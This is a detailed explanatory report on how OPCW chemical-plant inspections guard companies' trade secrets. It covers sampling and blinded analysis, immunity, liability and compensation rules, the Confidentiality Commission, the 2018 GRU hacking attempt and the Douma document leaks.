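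The OPCW's portable version could detect scheduled chemicals at concentrations of 1 to 10 parts per million, according to the US Commerce Department's *Sampling and Analysis* (2006), a bulletin for American companies. Inspectors used it only to find out whether a chemical was present, not to measure how much. This gives companies some protection, because a competitor would also want to know the proportions. But inspectors then have more difficulty telling a trace impurity from a main product, and by 2008 the OPCW was developing a way to estimate amounts.

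### The American mock inspections

In Senate testimony in April 1997, Bailey quoted a paper by Ray McGuire, a chemist at Lawrence Livermore, about mock inspections by the US government. In an early test, the team collected soil and water within a few metres of buildings where workers made rocket propellant, but took nothing from inside. From these samples, the laboratory could tell what the buildings were for and, in most cases, whether the propellant was for strategic or tactical missiles. It also identified key ingredients of some classified formulas, but could not work out exact formulas.

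The team then made three more collections, one by wiping surfaces and machinery inside the buildings and the other two by taking soil and waste water from just outside. The analysts identified the materials and some details of the processes. All these tests revealed classified information, but McGuire conceded that the analysts had needed to combine several methods each time and that many of the techniques would not be used in treaty inspections. Bailey included this concession in her written statement but left it out when she summarised the tests for the senators.

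The results from two industrial chemical plants are harder to dismiss because the analysts needed fewer techniques. At one plant, they could still detect production of a batch chemical at least three weeks after it ended, though McGuire thought this might have little commercial value. At the other, they used a gas chromatograph and mass spectrometer to identify the product, the intermediates and the reducing agents (chemicals that drive certain reactions). The soil and water they tested came from outside the buildings, so covering the equipment indoors would not have protected those secrets.

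McGuire's account names neither the plants nor the dates, and the government kept many details secret, so outsiders could not easily check it. The analysts also seem to have been free to identify anything they found. The tests are therefore good evidence of how much information a sample contains, but weak evidence of how much the OPCW would learn from it under the treaty's restrictions. The three-week trace would also help verification, since it would outlast the few days' notice that a plant gets.

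Bailey acknowledged that the negotiators had limited which compounds inspectors could look for and had discouraged inspectors from taking samples away. She argued that a spy could get around both limits. Research at Livermore had found that even thorough cleaning left some of a sample in the instrument that analysed it, and someone could analyse this residue later. To prevent this, a company would have to buy and keep every part that had touched its sample, at about $15,000 per inspection. She thought it more likely that a dishonest inspector would secretly wipe a surface with a handkerchief or collect air in a vial disguised as a pen.

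Rules about official samples cannot stop an inspector from secretly taking one. Escorts might notice, though Bailey doubted they would. But a contractor or delivery driver could do the same with less supervision, so the treaty adds only a little to this risk.

### From the sampling point to the instrument

In routine industry inspections, the Verification Annex allows inspectors to analyse samples to check for undeclared scheduled chemicals. The wording is "shall" for Schedule 2 sites and "may" for Schedule 3 and fourth-category sites. American regulations forbid any wider analysis unless the parties agree after consulting the company.

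The Commerce Department's bulletin describes how sampling works at an American plant. When the inspectors ask for a sample, government escorts check with the company that taking it would be safe and would not unnecessarily disrupt production. The escorts and inspectors then agree on which scheduled chemicals to look for and how. The sample comes from a point named in the facility agreement or, if there is no agreement, preferably from one the plant already uses for its own tests. Plant staff normally take the sample while the inspectors watch.

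The inspectors prepare the sample and divide it into eight parts:

| Parts | Purpose |
|---|---|
| 2 | Analysis on site |
| 1 | For the inspected government to keep |
| 1 | For the government and the inspectors to hold jointly |
| 4 | Reserve for outside laboratories |

If the two sides dispute a result, they can test another part of the same sample. But there are now eight containers to guard, each with the same secrets. The company can ask for any unused material back.

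The analysis may use the inspectors' instrument, the plant's own instrument or a mobile US Army laboratory. Representatives of the company, the government and the OPCW may be present. The Commerce Department also proposes that the plant first test some material from the same sampling point while American officials watch. This gives the company time to explain an awkward result, though a dishonest company could use that time to invent an explanation.

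Before testing the sample, the inspectors run clean solvent through the instrument, which can reveal contamination from earlier work. The plant disposes of the waste on site if it can; otherwise, the American officials arrange its removal. During its first trials, the OPCW also developed a way to seal the instrument when inspectors had to leave it in a shared laboratory. These measures deal with most of the material a spy might want, but the bulletin does not include Bailey's more expensive remedy of keeping the exposed parts.

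### Blinded analysis

One safeguard is a computer program called AMDIS, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology developed with support from the Defense Department. The program separates the overlapping signals from a mixture and compares each one with the OPCW Central Analytical Database, a library of compounds relevant to the treaty. It counts a compound as identified if the match is better than 80 per cent. In "blinded" mode, inspectors see only matches to the chemicals they are looking for, while "open" mode lets them examine everything the instrument has detected.

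Blinded analysis is an example of an information barrier, a technical device that gives inspectors the answer they need without showing them the secret data. At the hypothetical thiodiglycol plant, an inspector using open mode might see the solvent, the by-products and perhaps a compound that hinted at the catalyst. In blinded mode, the screen would show only thiodiglycol, which the company has declared. The inspector could report that the analysis had found no undeclared scheduled chemical, and the catalyst would remain secret.

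But the instrument has to detect the whole mixture before the program can hide any of it, and the computer stores the complete record. Someone who copied the file could analyse it later with a bigger library. The barrier therefore also depends on who controls the computer and whether the inspectors erase its hard drive before they leave.

Some governments objected that the OPCW's computer came with two commercial libraries of chemicals installed. The OPCW removed the libraries from the hard disc, although inspectors can still install them in open mode if the inspected government agrees. A company can also run AMDIS on its own instrument, which lets it keep the raw data but requires the inspectors to trust the company's equipment. The inspectors may therefore specify how to set up the instrument and watch the staff do it.

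Governments control what goes into the OPCW's database. Under the OPCW's (2024) rules, a group of experts checks each proposed entry, and the Director-General then asks the Executive Council to approve it. According to the OPCW, the database contained mass spectrometry data for 4,711 chemicals at the end of 2024, only 64 more than four years earlier. The OPCW (2025) reported that in 2025 the expert group recommended keeping the database's existing structure, which excludes chemical forensics data, for the time being. The database can thus help inspectors identify a chemical, but it is not designed to show them how someone made it.

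Because of this narrow focus, blinded analysis cannot reveal a chemical that is missing from the library. An inspector working in open mode might notice an unfamiliar signal and ask about it, but in blinded mode the screen looks the same whether the unlisted compound is a harmless solvent or a scheduled chemical that nobody has added to the library. A bigger library would reduce the problem, but one that covered every industrial chemical would no longer protect trade secrets.

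### The trial of 2006 to 2008

For nine years after the Convention took effect, inspectors took samples at Schedule 2 sites only a few times, at the request of the government concerned. The OPCW then tested sampling in 13 inspections in 13 countries from September 2006 to March 2008. It typically added two chemists to a team of three, and each inspection cost about €15,000 more than usual. The OPCW concluded that none of the plants was making, processing or consuming undeclared scheduled chemicals.

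The trial showed that gaps in the library were a real problem. One site had declared four Schedule 2 chemicals, and the database had no analytical data on three of them. The OPCW knew about those three from the company's declaration, but blinded analysis would have missed them at a plant that had not declared them. The OPCW said it was working to fill the gaps.

Only two of the 13 inspections used blinded mode. The Director-General took this as a sign that most governments no longer saw open mode as a threat to confidential business information. That may be true, but the OPCW had also urged governments to accept open mode because it gave inspectors more ways to identify a chemical. Governments chose the mode, and some of the companies may have preferred more protection.

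The program also produced many false matches, seeming to find scheduled chemicals that were not there. Scoop's *Cablegate* (2008) reproduces an October 2008 US State Department cable containing the OPCW's answers to American questions. By then inspectors had used sampling in 18 Schedule 2 inspections, ten of which had produced false matches. In another, they did find an undeclared scheduled chemical. The cable contains no explanation, but the chemical was not necessarily evidence of a violation. Inspectors in the trial had found traces of listed chemicals at several plants, and had expected them as impurities from the normal process.

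In eight of the ten inspections with false matches, the inspectors resolved the matches by looking more closely at the retention index or the pattern of fragments. In the other two, they had to consult a commercial library with the host government's agreement, which at the time was possible only in open mode. An innocent company that had insisted on blinded analysis might therefore have had to give up some of its secrecy to clear its name.

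False matches matter because an accusation of hiding a weapons chemical can have serious diplomatic consequences. In a presentation on sampling, the OPCW named false matches and process impurities as the method's biggest challenge. In 2008 it was developing a new blinded mode with access to a commercial library, which it hoped to have ready in 2009. In principle, this mode could use the larger library to reject a false match without showing inspectors what else was in the sample.

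### Sending samples to outside laboratories

If the analysis on site is inconclusive, the inspectors may need to send part of the sample to outside laboratories. The Convention then requires them to use at least two that the OPCW has designated after testing their skills. At the end of 2024, there were 30 designated laboratories in 25 countries for environmental samples, such as soil and water, and 18 in 14 countries for biomedical samples. Using two laboratories guards against mistakes but gives more people access to the sample, though each laboratory has signed a secrecy agreement.

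The UKNA tells British companies that samples may go to a designated laboratory only as a last resort and with the UKNA's agreement. A plant without enough space for the instrument can usually avoid sending samples to one. In three of the trial inspections, the OPCW's own chemists worked in a laboratory within two hours' drive of the plant.

The United States goes further with its 1998 law, which prohibits sending any sample from an American site to a foreign laboratory for analysis. In 2006 the United States had two designated laboratories, the Army's in Edgewood, Maryland, and one at Livermore, where McGuire and Bailey had worked. It could therefore meet the treaty's minimum without sending anything abroad. The ban protects American companies from foreign laboratories with links to competitors, but other governments have to trust the work of two laboratories that serve the country under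 inspection.

The main objection to the ban is that any other government could claim the same right, including one with something to hide. Most could not offer the same substitute, because the 30 environmental laboratories are spread over 25 countries, so at most five countries can have more than one. If a country with fewer than two laboratories banned the export of samples, it would block the second analysis that the treaty requires.

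A good defence of the American rule for routine inspections is that inspectors can still analyse the sample at the plant with their own instrument, and should rarely need to send it any further. In a challenge inspection, though, the accusing government would have much more reason to want a foreign laboratory to confirm the result.

### How often inspectors take samples

The cable also records a dispute about when inspectors may ask for a sample. After an inspection in the United States in November 2007, American officials questioned the reasons for the sampling and the scope of the analysis. They argued that inspectors should link each request to their mandate and the risks at that site, and should first consider less intrusive methods. The OPCW replied that the word "shall" in the Verification Annex was reason enough, and that sampling at Schedule 2 sites was as routine as checking records.

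The OPCW had the better case on the wording, but the American position fits better with the Convention's general rule that verification should be as unintrusive as possible. Practice has also turned out closer to the American position. In 2008 the OPCW planned eight to ten inspections with sampling that year, up to 12 the next, and gradual growth after that. Its figures for 2015 to 2024 show that the growth did not last. For 2025, it reported that inspectors had completed all six planned sampling missions.

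| Year | Industry inspections | With sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 241 | 11 |
| 2016 | 241 | 11 |
| 2017 | 241 | 10 |
| 2018 | 241 | 9 |
| 2019 | 241 | 6 |
| 2020 | 82 | 1 |
| 2021 | 80 | 0 |
| 2022 | 160 | 0 |
| 2023 | 196 | 1 |
| 2024 | 200 | 6 |
| 2025 | 200 | 6 |

The pandemic probably explains most of the gap from 2020 to 2022, but not the earlier fall from 11 inspections to six. The extra cost may have contributed.

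Inspectors have also begun to use some of this limited capacity outside Schedule 2. In both 2024 and 2025 they took samples at a British plant in the fourth category, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. So at most five of the 42 inspections at Schedule 2 sites in 2024 included sampling. In the other 37 or more, inspectors relied on records and what they could see.

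## Who investigates and who pays when a secret leaks

Inspectors remember much of what they learn at a plant, and one of them could later repeat it to a competitor. If that happens, the company may be unable to make anyone pay for the damage. Under paragraph 22 of the OPCW's Confidentiality Annex, the organisation "shall not be held liable for any breach of confidentiality" by its staff. The inspector normally has immunity, so a court cannot hear a case against him unless the Director-General agrees.

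A practical argument for the exemption is that member governments fund the OPCW, so an award for a valuable chemical process would come out of their contributions, including those of the company's own government. But the exemption means that the organisation that hires, trains and supervises the inspectors pays nothing when they leak a secret.

Paragraph 22 refers to breaches that staff commit, so a company could argue that it does not apply if criminals steal files from the OPCW's computers. The OPCW could reply that poor computer security is a failure by its staff, so paragraph 22 does apply. *Los privilegios e inmunidades de la Organización para la Prohibición* (Dojas, 2015), an article by a former OPCW legal adviser, notes that the organisation can in general owe compensation for damage that its agents cause in their official work, despite its immunity from lawsuits. The company would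 still have to find a court or tribunal able to hear the claim.

### Immunity and its limits

The Verification Annex, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives inspectors diplomatic immunity from the time they enter a country until they leave it. The authorities may not arrest them or search their papers. After they leave, inspectors keep their immunity only for what they did as part of their official duties.

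An inspector who sells a recipe arguably has no lasting immunity for the sale, because selling it was not part of his duties, even though learning it was. If so, a court could hear the case after he had left the country, without the Director-General's permission. The OPCW Policy on Confidentiality assumes instead that former employees may still have immunity for what they did in office, and that the Director-General may have to waive it. A prosecutor would probably want a waiver anyway, to avoid a long argument over what counts as an official act.

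The Director-General may waive an inspector's immunity if the immunity would impede the course of justice and waiving it would not harm the Convention's implementation. The OPCW sets stricter conditions for leaks in its Policy. The breach must be serious, the person responsible must be known, and the breach must have caused somebody damage. The employee can appeal the decision.

The requirement of damage might delay a prosecution. A company has the best chance of limiting the harm if it learns of a leak before its rival has built a plant, but at that point it may not have lost any money. Even then, the Director-General can discipline the employee and propose urgent steps to protect the company's interests.

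A waiver does not guarantee a trial either. Governments decide case by case whether their courts have jurisdiction, and the inspector may have gone home to a country whose government is reluctant to prosecute him. If he lives in one of the four countries outside the Convention, the Director-General can only ask the Executive Council or the Conference for permission to approach that country's government.

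### How the OPCW investigates

The Policy distinguishes a breach of confidentiality from a violation of the duty to protect confidential information. A breach is any unauthorised disclosure of OPCW information, whatever its intention or consequences. An inspector who emails a flow diagram to the wrong person commits a breach even if the recipient has no use for it. A violation occurs when someone breaks the rules in a way that creates a clear risk of disclosure, for example by leaving the diagram in an unlocked hotel room, even if nobody sees it. In practice, the same act is often both a breach and a violation.

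The Director-General must open an investigation if the known facts support a reasonable belief that a violation has occurred, or if a State Party alleges a breach. The government should make the allegation in writing and, if possible, describe the information, the time and place of the leak, and the likely damage. A company cannot trigger an investigation this way, so it has to persuade its government to complain.

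This duty to investigate is weaker than it seems. The Director-General starts with a preliminary review and may close the matter unless there is a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence that, if true, could lead a reasonable person to conclude that a violation had occurred. If there is one, the investigators can examine the OPCW's records, interview its staff, and consult governments and the industry representatives those governments nominate. Staff must provide relevant facts, but the investigators may not coerce anyone. Governments have to cooperate only "to the extent possible".

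During the investigation, the OPCW can take a suspected employee off certain duties, block his access to information, stop his pay or suspend him. If it takes more than three months, the Director-General should send the accusing government a progress report explaining the delay. The suspect does not receive this report. If the obstacles are too great, the Director-General may end the investigation and ask the Confidentiality Commission to consider the case.

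The final report assesses how serious the breach was. It considers whether the employee acted deliberately, which rules he broke, how much damage he caused or could have caused, and whether anyone profited. The accused employee and the accusing government receive the full report, and other governments can request a version without the confidential details. If the investigation finds no breach or violation, the report should say so and clear the accused.

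The Director-General disciplines current employees under the staff rules. For former employees, the possible penalties are a written reprimand, a ban on working for the OPCW again, and the loss of financial benefits, such as those from its Provident Fund. Losing savings could hurt, but the other two penalties would matter little to someone who had already taken a well-paid job with a competitor.

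If a company appears to have profited from the leak, its government may have to take "appropriate legal action", though the Policy lets that government choose the action. A government that itself leaked OPCW information must explain how it handled the information, and the Director-General may ask the Executive Council to pursue the matter.

The weakness of this procedure is that the Director-General has primary responsibility for protecting secrets, directs the investigation when that protection fails, and decides whether to waive the suspect's immunity. A finding of serious misconduct would embarrass the organisation he runs. The accusing government does at least see the full report, and it can take the dispute to the Confidentiality Commission if it is dissatisfied.

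### The Confidentiality Commission

The Commission has 20 members, four from each of the OPCW's five regional groups. The Conference appoints them for two-year terms, and they serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their governments. Their backgrounds include law, data security, military security and the chemical industry. They sign secrecy agreements, but some may also be their countries' diplomats at the OPCW. Dojas leaves open whether a government waives such a person's diplomatic immunity by nominating him.

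The Commission can hear a dispute between a State Party and the OPCW over a breach, or a confidentiality dispute that two States Parties agree to bring to it. The Conference can also refer other cases to it. A company cannot start a case. However, the OPCW's *Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (2013) allows the Commission to hear the views of a third party with a substantial interest, so a company might be heard if its government brought the case.

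The accusing side files a statement that describes the leak, estimates the damage and names the remedy it wants. The other side has 30 days to reply, and the Commission's chair must offer mediation within 21 days after that. One or more Commission members act as mediators. If the two sides sign a settlement, the Commission certifies it.

If mediation fails, the two sides can agree to conciliation by a five-member panel, to which each side may nominate one member. Alternatively, the Commission may hold a hearing to establish the facts, where each side has to prove the facts it relies on. This could be difficult for a government if the OPCW holds most of the evidence, but the Commission can order the parties to produce documents and the Director-General to investigate further.

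Within 30 days of the hearing, the Commission reports on whether there was a breach, who was responsible and how much damage it caused. It also recommends a remedy, but its recommendations are not binding. If it recommended that the OPCW pay for a company's loss, the organisation could cite paragraph 22 and refuse.

Arbitration can produce a binding decision, but the Policy offers it only when two States Parties agree to it. The operating procedures mention arbitration rules for disputes between states and international organisations, which suggests their drafters thought the OPCW might sometimes take part. The OPCW's *Amendments to the Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (2022) did not settle whether it can, because they only updated references to the Policy.

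None of these procedures entitles a company to money. The Policy expressly leaves compensation to the States Parties, which may deal with it in national law or in agreements with the OPCW.

### The American promise to pay

The United States filled much of this gap in its 1998 law implementing the Convention. The compensation rules, in 22 U.S.C. § 6713, build on the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. The law requires courts to treat an OPCW inspector's actions under the Convention as actions of the United States for a public purpose. The government therefore cannot avoid paying by arguing that the inspector was a foreigner working for someone else.

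A company that wants compensation must notify the State Department at least a year before filing a claim in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the government. During that year, the department must seek redress through diplomacy, the Convention's own procedures and any other suitable means. The waiting period does not count towards the deadline for suing.

In court, the company must first make a prima facie case that an OPCW official's acts or omissions led to the unauthorised disclosure or taking of its proprietary information. The government must then disprove the claim. This shift in the burden of proof helps considerably, because the company cannot search the OPCW's files or force an inspector with immunity to testify. The judge must consider how valuable and significant the information was, whether it was available elsewhere, whether it was a trade secret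 or had similar protection, and whether the same technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection.

The company can also sue the United States in a federal district court over torts, or civil wrongs, by American officials or OPCW staff. These claims do not require a year's notice, but the law does not shift the burden of proof for them either. In both kinds of case, the government gives up sovereign immunity, the rule against suing a state without its consent. A separate provision lets the company sue a foreign person or business that obtained the company's property through such a tort.

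The government is then supposed to recover the money from those responsible. Once a court holds the United States liable, the inspector faces sanctions for at least ten years, as does any foreign person or company that knowingly encouraged or helped him to leak. They cannot buy American arms or controlled technology or borrow from American banks, and the President must block their property under US jurisdiction to recover the money. A country that knowingly encouraged the leak faces sanctions for at least five years, including the loss of military and most economic aid. The President may waive sanctions on a country for national security reasons, but the law has no such waiver for individuals and companies. The government may suspend sanctions early if the offender fully reimburses it.

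The Attorney General may also sue a foreign government that directed one of its nationals, serving as an inspector, to leak information and then refuses to reimburse the United States.

Another section of the U.S. Code provides for up to five years in prison for American officials who wilfully disclose confidential business information, and extends this rule to OPCW staff. It also exempts the information from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act. The government may still publish the information in the national interest, but it must normally give the company 30 days' notice and, if the company objects, a hearing. The OPCW's own rules do not require this.

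Immunity would largely protect an inspector from the prison sentence, so the Senate also tried to make a waiver of that immunity more likely. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *U.S. Senate's Conditions to Ratification of the CWC* (1997), the President must notify Congress if there is persuasive evidence that an OPCW employee wilfully leaked an American company's secrets and caused it a loss. If the Director-General has not waived the employee's immunity 270 days later, the United States must withhold half of its annual contribution to the OPCW. It resumes full payment when the Director-General grants the waiver or the President certifies that the matter is resolved to the victim's satisfaction.

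This incentive is strong, but it is awkward because the Director-General is supposed to decide independently of governments. A threat to the budget makes that harder, particularly if the evidence against the employee is weak.

### One leak under both systems

Suppose the invented thiodiglycol plant is in the United States. During a visit, its managers let one inspector read the name of the secret catalyst. He also remembers enough of the process to write down a recipe, which he sells to a foreign competitor. Two years later, the competitor opens its own plant and wins three of the company's nine customers. The company puts its loss at $4 million.

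Under the Convention, the company would first have to persuade the American government to allege a breach. If the investigators found payments from the competitor to the inspector, the OPCW could dismiss him. The Director-General could waive the inspector's immunity, since the culprit would be known and the loss serious. The competitor's government would have to take appropriate legal action. If the United States remained dissatisfied, the Commission might confirm the $4 million loss and recommend compensation, but the company could still receive nothing.

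Under American law, the company would notify the State Department and wait a year. The department could use this time to request an OPCW investigation and obtain the full report. If the report confirmed the leak, the government would struggle to disprove the company's claim, and the court could order the government to pay. The award might not be $4 million, because just compensation usually depends on the property's market value rather than lost sales. The government would then impose sanctions on the inspector and the competitor.

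| | OPCW procedures | American law |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start a case | A State Party or the Director-General | The company |
| Who decides | The Director-General, then possibly the Confidentiality Commission | A federal court |
| Who has to prove the source | At a Commission hearing, each side proves the facts it relies on | The company makes a prima facie case, then the government must disprove it |
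| Main time limit | A progress report after three months | A year's notice before a claim for taken property |
| Who has to pay the company | Nobody | The United States, if the claim succeeds |
| What the inspector risks | Discipline and the loss of immunity | At least ten years of sanctions, a visa ban and possibly prison |

The company would be in a much weaker position if the recipe had leaked from a foreign ministry. The American compensation rules cover the actions of OPCW and American officials but not those of other governments, so they do little about leaks from the copies of declarations that the OPCW sends to those governments. The company could try to show that the OPCW had sent the ministry more than it should have, but this would be difficult if the OPCW had followed its own rules.

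### Companies in Britain and the Netherlands

Britain appears to have no comparable compensation scheme. If the thiodiglycol plant were there, its owner would probably do best to sue the competitor for breach of confidence. An English court can award damages and forbid further use of a secret if the competitor knew, or should have known, that the information was confidential. But the judgment might be worth little if the competitor had no property or customers in Britain.

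The company would have more trouble with the inspector. British law gives inspectors the immunities in the Verification Annex while they are in the country for an inspection. If the Director-General waived an inspector's immunity, a British minister would also have to issue a notice. Even then, an individual inspector would be unlikely to have $4 million. An American company could collect from its own government. A British company could in principle recover its whole loss, but only from a defendant who had enough money and was within reach of a court.

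A company might try to sue the OPCW in the Netherlands, where it has its headquarters. Under its agreement with the Dutch government, the OPCW must provide a suitable way to settle private-law disputes to which it is a party. Dojas lists the arrangements for employees, contractors, governments and other international organisations, but mentions none for a company harmed by a leak.

The company could argue that a Dutch court should set the OPCW's immunity aside because there was no reasonable alternative. Some courts have accepted this argument against other international organisations. Dojas considers it possible but unlikely that a court would accept it against the OPCW, and cites a 2012 judgment in which the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the UN's immunity against a suit by relatives of Srebrenica massacre victims. Even if the court set immunity aside, the company would still face paragraph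 22, and it could not seize the OPCW's property to enforce a judgment. A Dutch company would therefore probably also have to pursue the competitor.

### Proving where a leak came from

All these remedies depend on evidence that the secret leaked through the OPCW. A competitor that makes a similar product may have hired a former employee, hacked the company's computers, analysed its product, or developed the process independently. Most of the few chemical companies that answered the 1992 survey on industrial espionage had already suffered attempted thefts, so an inspector would often be one of several suspects.

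The timing of the competitor's success would usually be weak evidence. Inspectors return to a typical British Schedule 2 site every few years, so almost any theft would happen fairly close to an inspection, whoever was responsible. Stronger evidence would be that the competitor had copied something only the inspectors had seen, or repeated a mistake from a document shown to nobody else. A company can strengthen its case by recording which inspector saw each sensitive document, and its own staff and the government escorts are there to take notes.

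American law helps the company by shifting the burden of proof to the government once the company has made a prima facie case, but this could also make the government pay for somebody else's theft. To disprove a claim, the government would have to show that the OPCW was not the source of the leak, and it cannot force the organisation to hand over its access records. If judges accepted little more than suspicious timing as a prima facie case, a company that had lost its recipe to a former employee might win compensation from taxpayers. But the burden would shift too late to help most companies if judges demanded much stronger evidence.

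A lawsuit could also spread the secret further. American law allows the government to disclose confidential information when it is relevant to a court case. The government must protect the information as far as practicable without impairing the proceedings. A company with a good claim might therefore hesitate to tell a court exactly what it had lost.

### Deterrence or reassurance

The compensation would not deter a dishonest inspector, because the US government pays it. It does give the government a financial reason to reject inspectors it distrusts and escort the others carefully. Discipline, prosecution and sanctions are more likely to deter the inspector and the competitor, if they expect someone to trace the leak.

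The American sanctions would worry a competitor that sells to the United States or borrows from American banks. They would matter much less to a state-owned company with no American business, and its government might hope the President would waive the sanctions on the country itself.

Most of the sanctions also apply only after a court has held the United States liable. If the government defeats the company's claim, it cannot use those sanctions to punish the inspector and the competitor. The law is unclear on whether an out-of-court settlement would trigger them. The company's right to sue the competitor directly does not depend on the government's liability, so it may be a more dependable deterrent.

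The law is more convincing as reassurance. An American company that can trace a leak to an inspector can sue a defendant able to pay, without needing another government's cooperation. This partly answers the fears that Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical expressed to the Senate a year before the law passed.

No court appears to have ruled on a claim under section 6713, and no dispute had reached the Confidentiality Commission by 2015, according to Dojas. A company considering suing therefore cannot know how much evidence a judge would require before making the government disprove its claim.

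## The record of leaks since 1997

OPCW inspectors have been visiting chemical plants for almost thirty years, and no company is publicly known to have lost a trade secret because of them. This is reassuring only to the extent that there were many chances for a leak and someone was likely to notice one. The OPCW has also faced an attempted break-in by Russian intelligence officers and a leak of its most highly classified documents, though neither is known to have exposed a company's secrets.

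### The number of inspections

The OPCW completed its 3,000th industry inspection on 21 August 2015. It carried out another 1,682 from 2016 to 2024, according to yearly counts it published in 2025. Adding the 200 inspections of 2025 brings the total to 4,882, plus those in the last four months of 2015. This fits the OPCW's own total of almost 4,900 by August 2025, and the 5,000th inspection probably took place in 2026.

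A typical team has two to four members, so individual inspectors have made roughly 10,000 to 20,000 plant visits. On each visit, the inspector could have remembered a process and later sold it.

### A commission without a case

No dispute had reached the Confidentiality Commission by May 2016, when its members met for the eighteenth time and, according to the OPCW, practised handling one. They were still practising in 2024, when Melono told them that their mock case would cover conciliation and arbitration, with help for the first time from the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, which has been the Commission's registry since 1998. Members may serve for at most six years in a row, so many have presumably left without ever handling a real dispute.

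There is no sign of a case since then. The OPCW's *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) mentions no dispute, recording only that the States Parties noted the report of the Commission's 27th meeting in November 2025. But the public record is thin. The OPCW's online list of the Commission's documents, *Confidentiality Commission*, includes reports of only the first two meetings, in 1997 and 1998.

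Even a complete record would be weak evidence of how often trade secrets leak, because a leak must pass several stages to become a case. The company must notice the leak, suspect the OPCW and persuade its government to complain. The government must then be dissatisfied enough with the Director-General's investigation to take the matter further. If a leak had an even chance of passing each of these four stages, only one in sixteen would reach the Commission, and there would be a 46 per cent chance that a dozen leaks produced no case.

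### What the OPCW reports each year

The Director-General's annual report on confidentiality would be the natural place to disclose a breach. The States Parties considered and noted the report for 2024 at their November 2025 meeting. The OPCW recorded no government statements on the report, although many governments spoke about Syria, the budget and artificial intelligence. A government that believed the OPCW had leaked its companies' secrets could have said so at the meeting, but might well have preferred to complain in private.

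In its general report on 2024, the OPCW counted 10 incidents in which governments mishandled confidential information, down from 25, and said the fall followed training for National Authorities. The report does not describe the mistakes or state whether any involved company data. An incident might be as minor as sending a classified form by ordinary email.

These incidents are some evidence that confidential information is most likely to leak through governments, as the wide distribution of redacted declarations would suggest. They probably also understate the problem. The OPCW can easily notice when a document reaches The Hague by the wrong route, but it would not normally know if a foreign official had shown a declaration to a local manufacturer.

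The OPCW also reports frequent phishing and malware attacks in 2024, many sophisticated and aimed at particular employees. That year it introduced a tool to control privileged accounts, which give their users unusually wide access to its computers. Its buildings also needed work to meet the United Nations' minimum security standards, including new gates, a new perimeter fence and better detection of intruders. This would cost €6 million, of which about €2 million was still unfunded.

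### The hacking attempt of April 2018

Four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, flew to the Netherlands on diplomatic passports on 10 April 2018. Three days later, Dutch military intelligence caught them in the car park of a hotel next to the OPCW's headquarters. The boot of their rented car contained equipment for breaking into Wi-Fi networks at short range, with an antenna pointed at the OPCW. The Dutch authorities kept the equipment and put the men on a flight to Moscow.

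The Dutch defence ministry made the case public on 4 October. It said the officers had also planned to travel to Switzerland, where a laboratory in Spiez analyses samples for the OPCW. Russia denied that the officers had been on a hacking mission and called their trip routine.

The timing suggests that the officers wanted information about the OPCW's investigations rather than industrial secrets. The OPCW had just examined the nerve agent used against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, and was preparing to investigate an alleged chemical attack in Syria, Russia's ally. Even if the officers had got into the Wi-Fi network, they should not have been able to reach company declarations, which the OPCW kept on isolated computers. But stolen passwords and emails might have helped them identify an employee with access to those computers.

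Dutch counterintelligence stopped the attempt, rather than anything in the Confidentiality Annex. The OPCW has no intelligence service and depends on its host country to stop foreign spies. The case also shows that a serious security incident can stay secret for almost six months, even when the authorities have caught the culprits and intend to expose them.

### The Douma documents

The alleged attack in Syria took place on 7 April 2018 in Douma, a town near Damascus. An OPCW Fact-Finding Mission investigated and concluded in March 2019 that there were reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon. The Syrian government and Russia denied that Syrian forces had carried out a chemical attack and accused insurgents of staging one.

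In May 2019 a website critical of the OPCW's findings published an internal OPCW engineering assessment of two gas cylinders from Douma. According to the assessment, the cylinders had probably been placed by hand rather than dropped from an aircraft, which would cast doubt on the case against the Syrian government. The Director-General ordered an inquiry. His deputy was the senior investigating officer, and the investigators came from outside the organisation.

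The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) is the most detailed public account of how its secrecy rules failed. The investigators interviewed 29 people and concluded that two former inspectors, whom they called A and B, had committed "deliberate and premeditated" breaches.

Inspector A had helped the mission from its command post in Damascus but was not a member of it. In July 2018 he contacted companies, without permission, about a study of the cylinders, and the team leader told him to stop. The following month he recruited university professors to help him and led them to believe the OPCW had officially engaged them. Later, after he promised to give the university only public material, a senior official who did not know about the team leader's order gave him written authorisation.

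He gave the professors a USB drive that also contained documents and images classified as Highly Protected. He corresponded with them through a personal Gmail account and showed his assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it.

Inspector B left the OPCW at the end of August 2018 but kept discussing Highly Protected information about Douma with its staff, some of whom, like him, had no need to know it. In August 2019, he was still trying to recruit people inside the organisation to challenge the final report.

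The investigators could not prove that either man had sent the assessment to the website. Neither cooperated, and Inspector A would not name the people who had seen his work. While the inquiry was still under way, WikiLeaks published an internal email on 23 November and five more documents on 14 December, according to Al-Bab's *Leaked OPCW documents*, a critical review of the material.

### The inspectors' side

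Ian Henderson, the engineer who wrote the assessment, gave his account to members of the UN Security Council in January 2020. According to a summary circulated by the United Nations (2020), he said the Douma team had serious doubts by July 2018 that a chemical attack had happened. He wanted scientists and engineers to settle the question. He also said he was not a whistle-blower and still held the OPCW in the highest regard.

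Consortium News' *New Leaks Shatter OPCW’s Attacks on Douma Whistleblowers* (2020) goes further than this summary, arguing that a longer written statement by Henderson strengthens suspicions that the OPCW's leaders covered up a staged attack. The article openly sides with the inspectors, and the staff dispute could also have been an ordinary disagreement about incomplete evidence.

The Director-General, Fernando Arias, rejected the inspectors' account, saying they "could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence", in remarks reprinted in Diplomat Magazine's *OPCW* (2020). He said they knew little about the later work because the mission did most of its analysis in the seven months before the final report. The OPCW also says that Inspector B agreed in writing to the interim report of July 2018. That is hard to reconcile with Henderson's description of the team's mood, though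 people sometimes sign reports despite their doubts.

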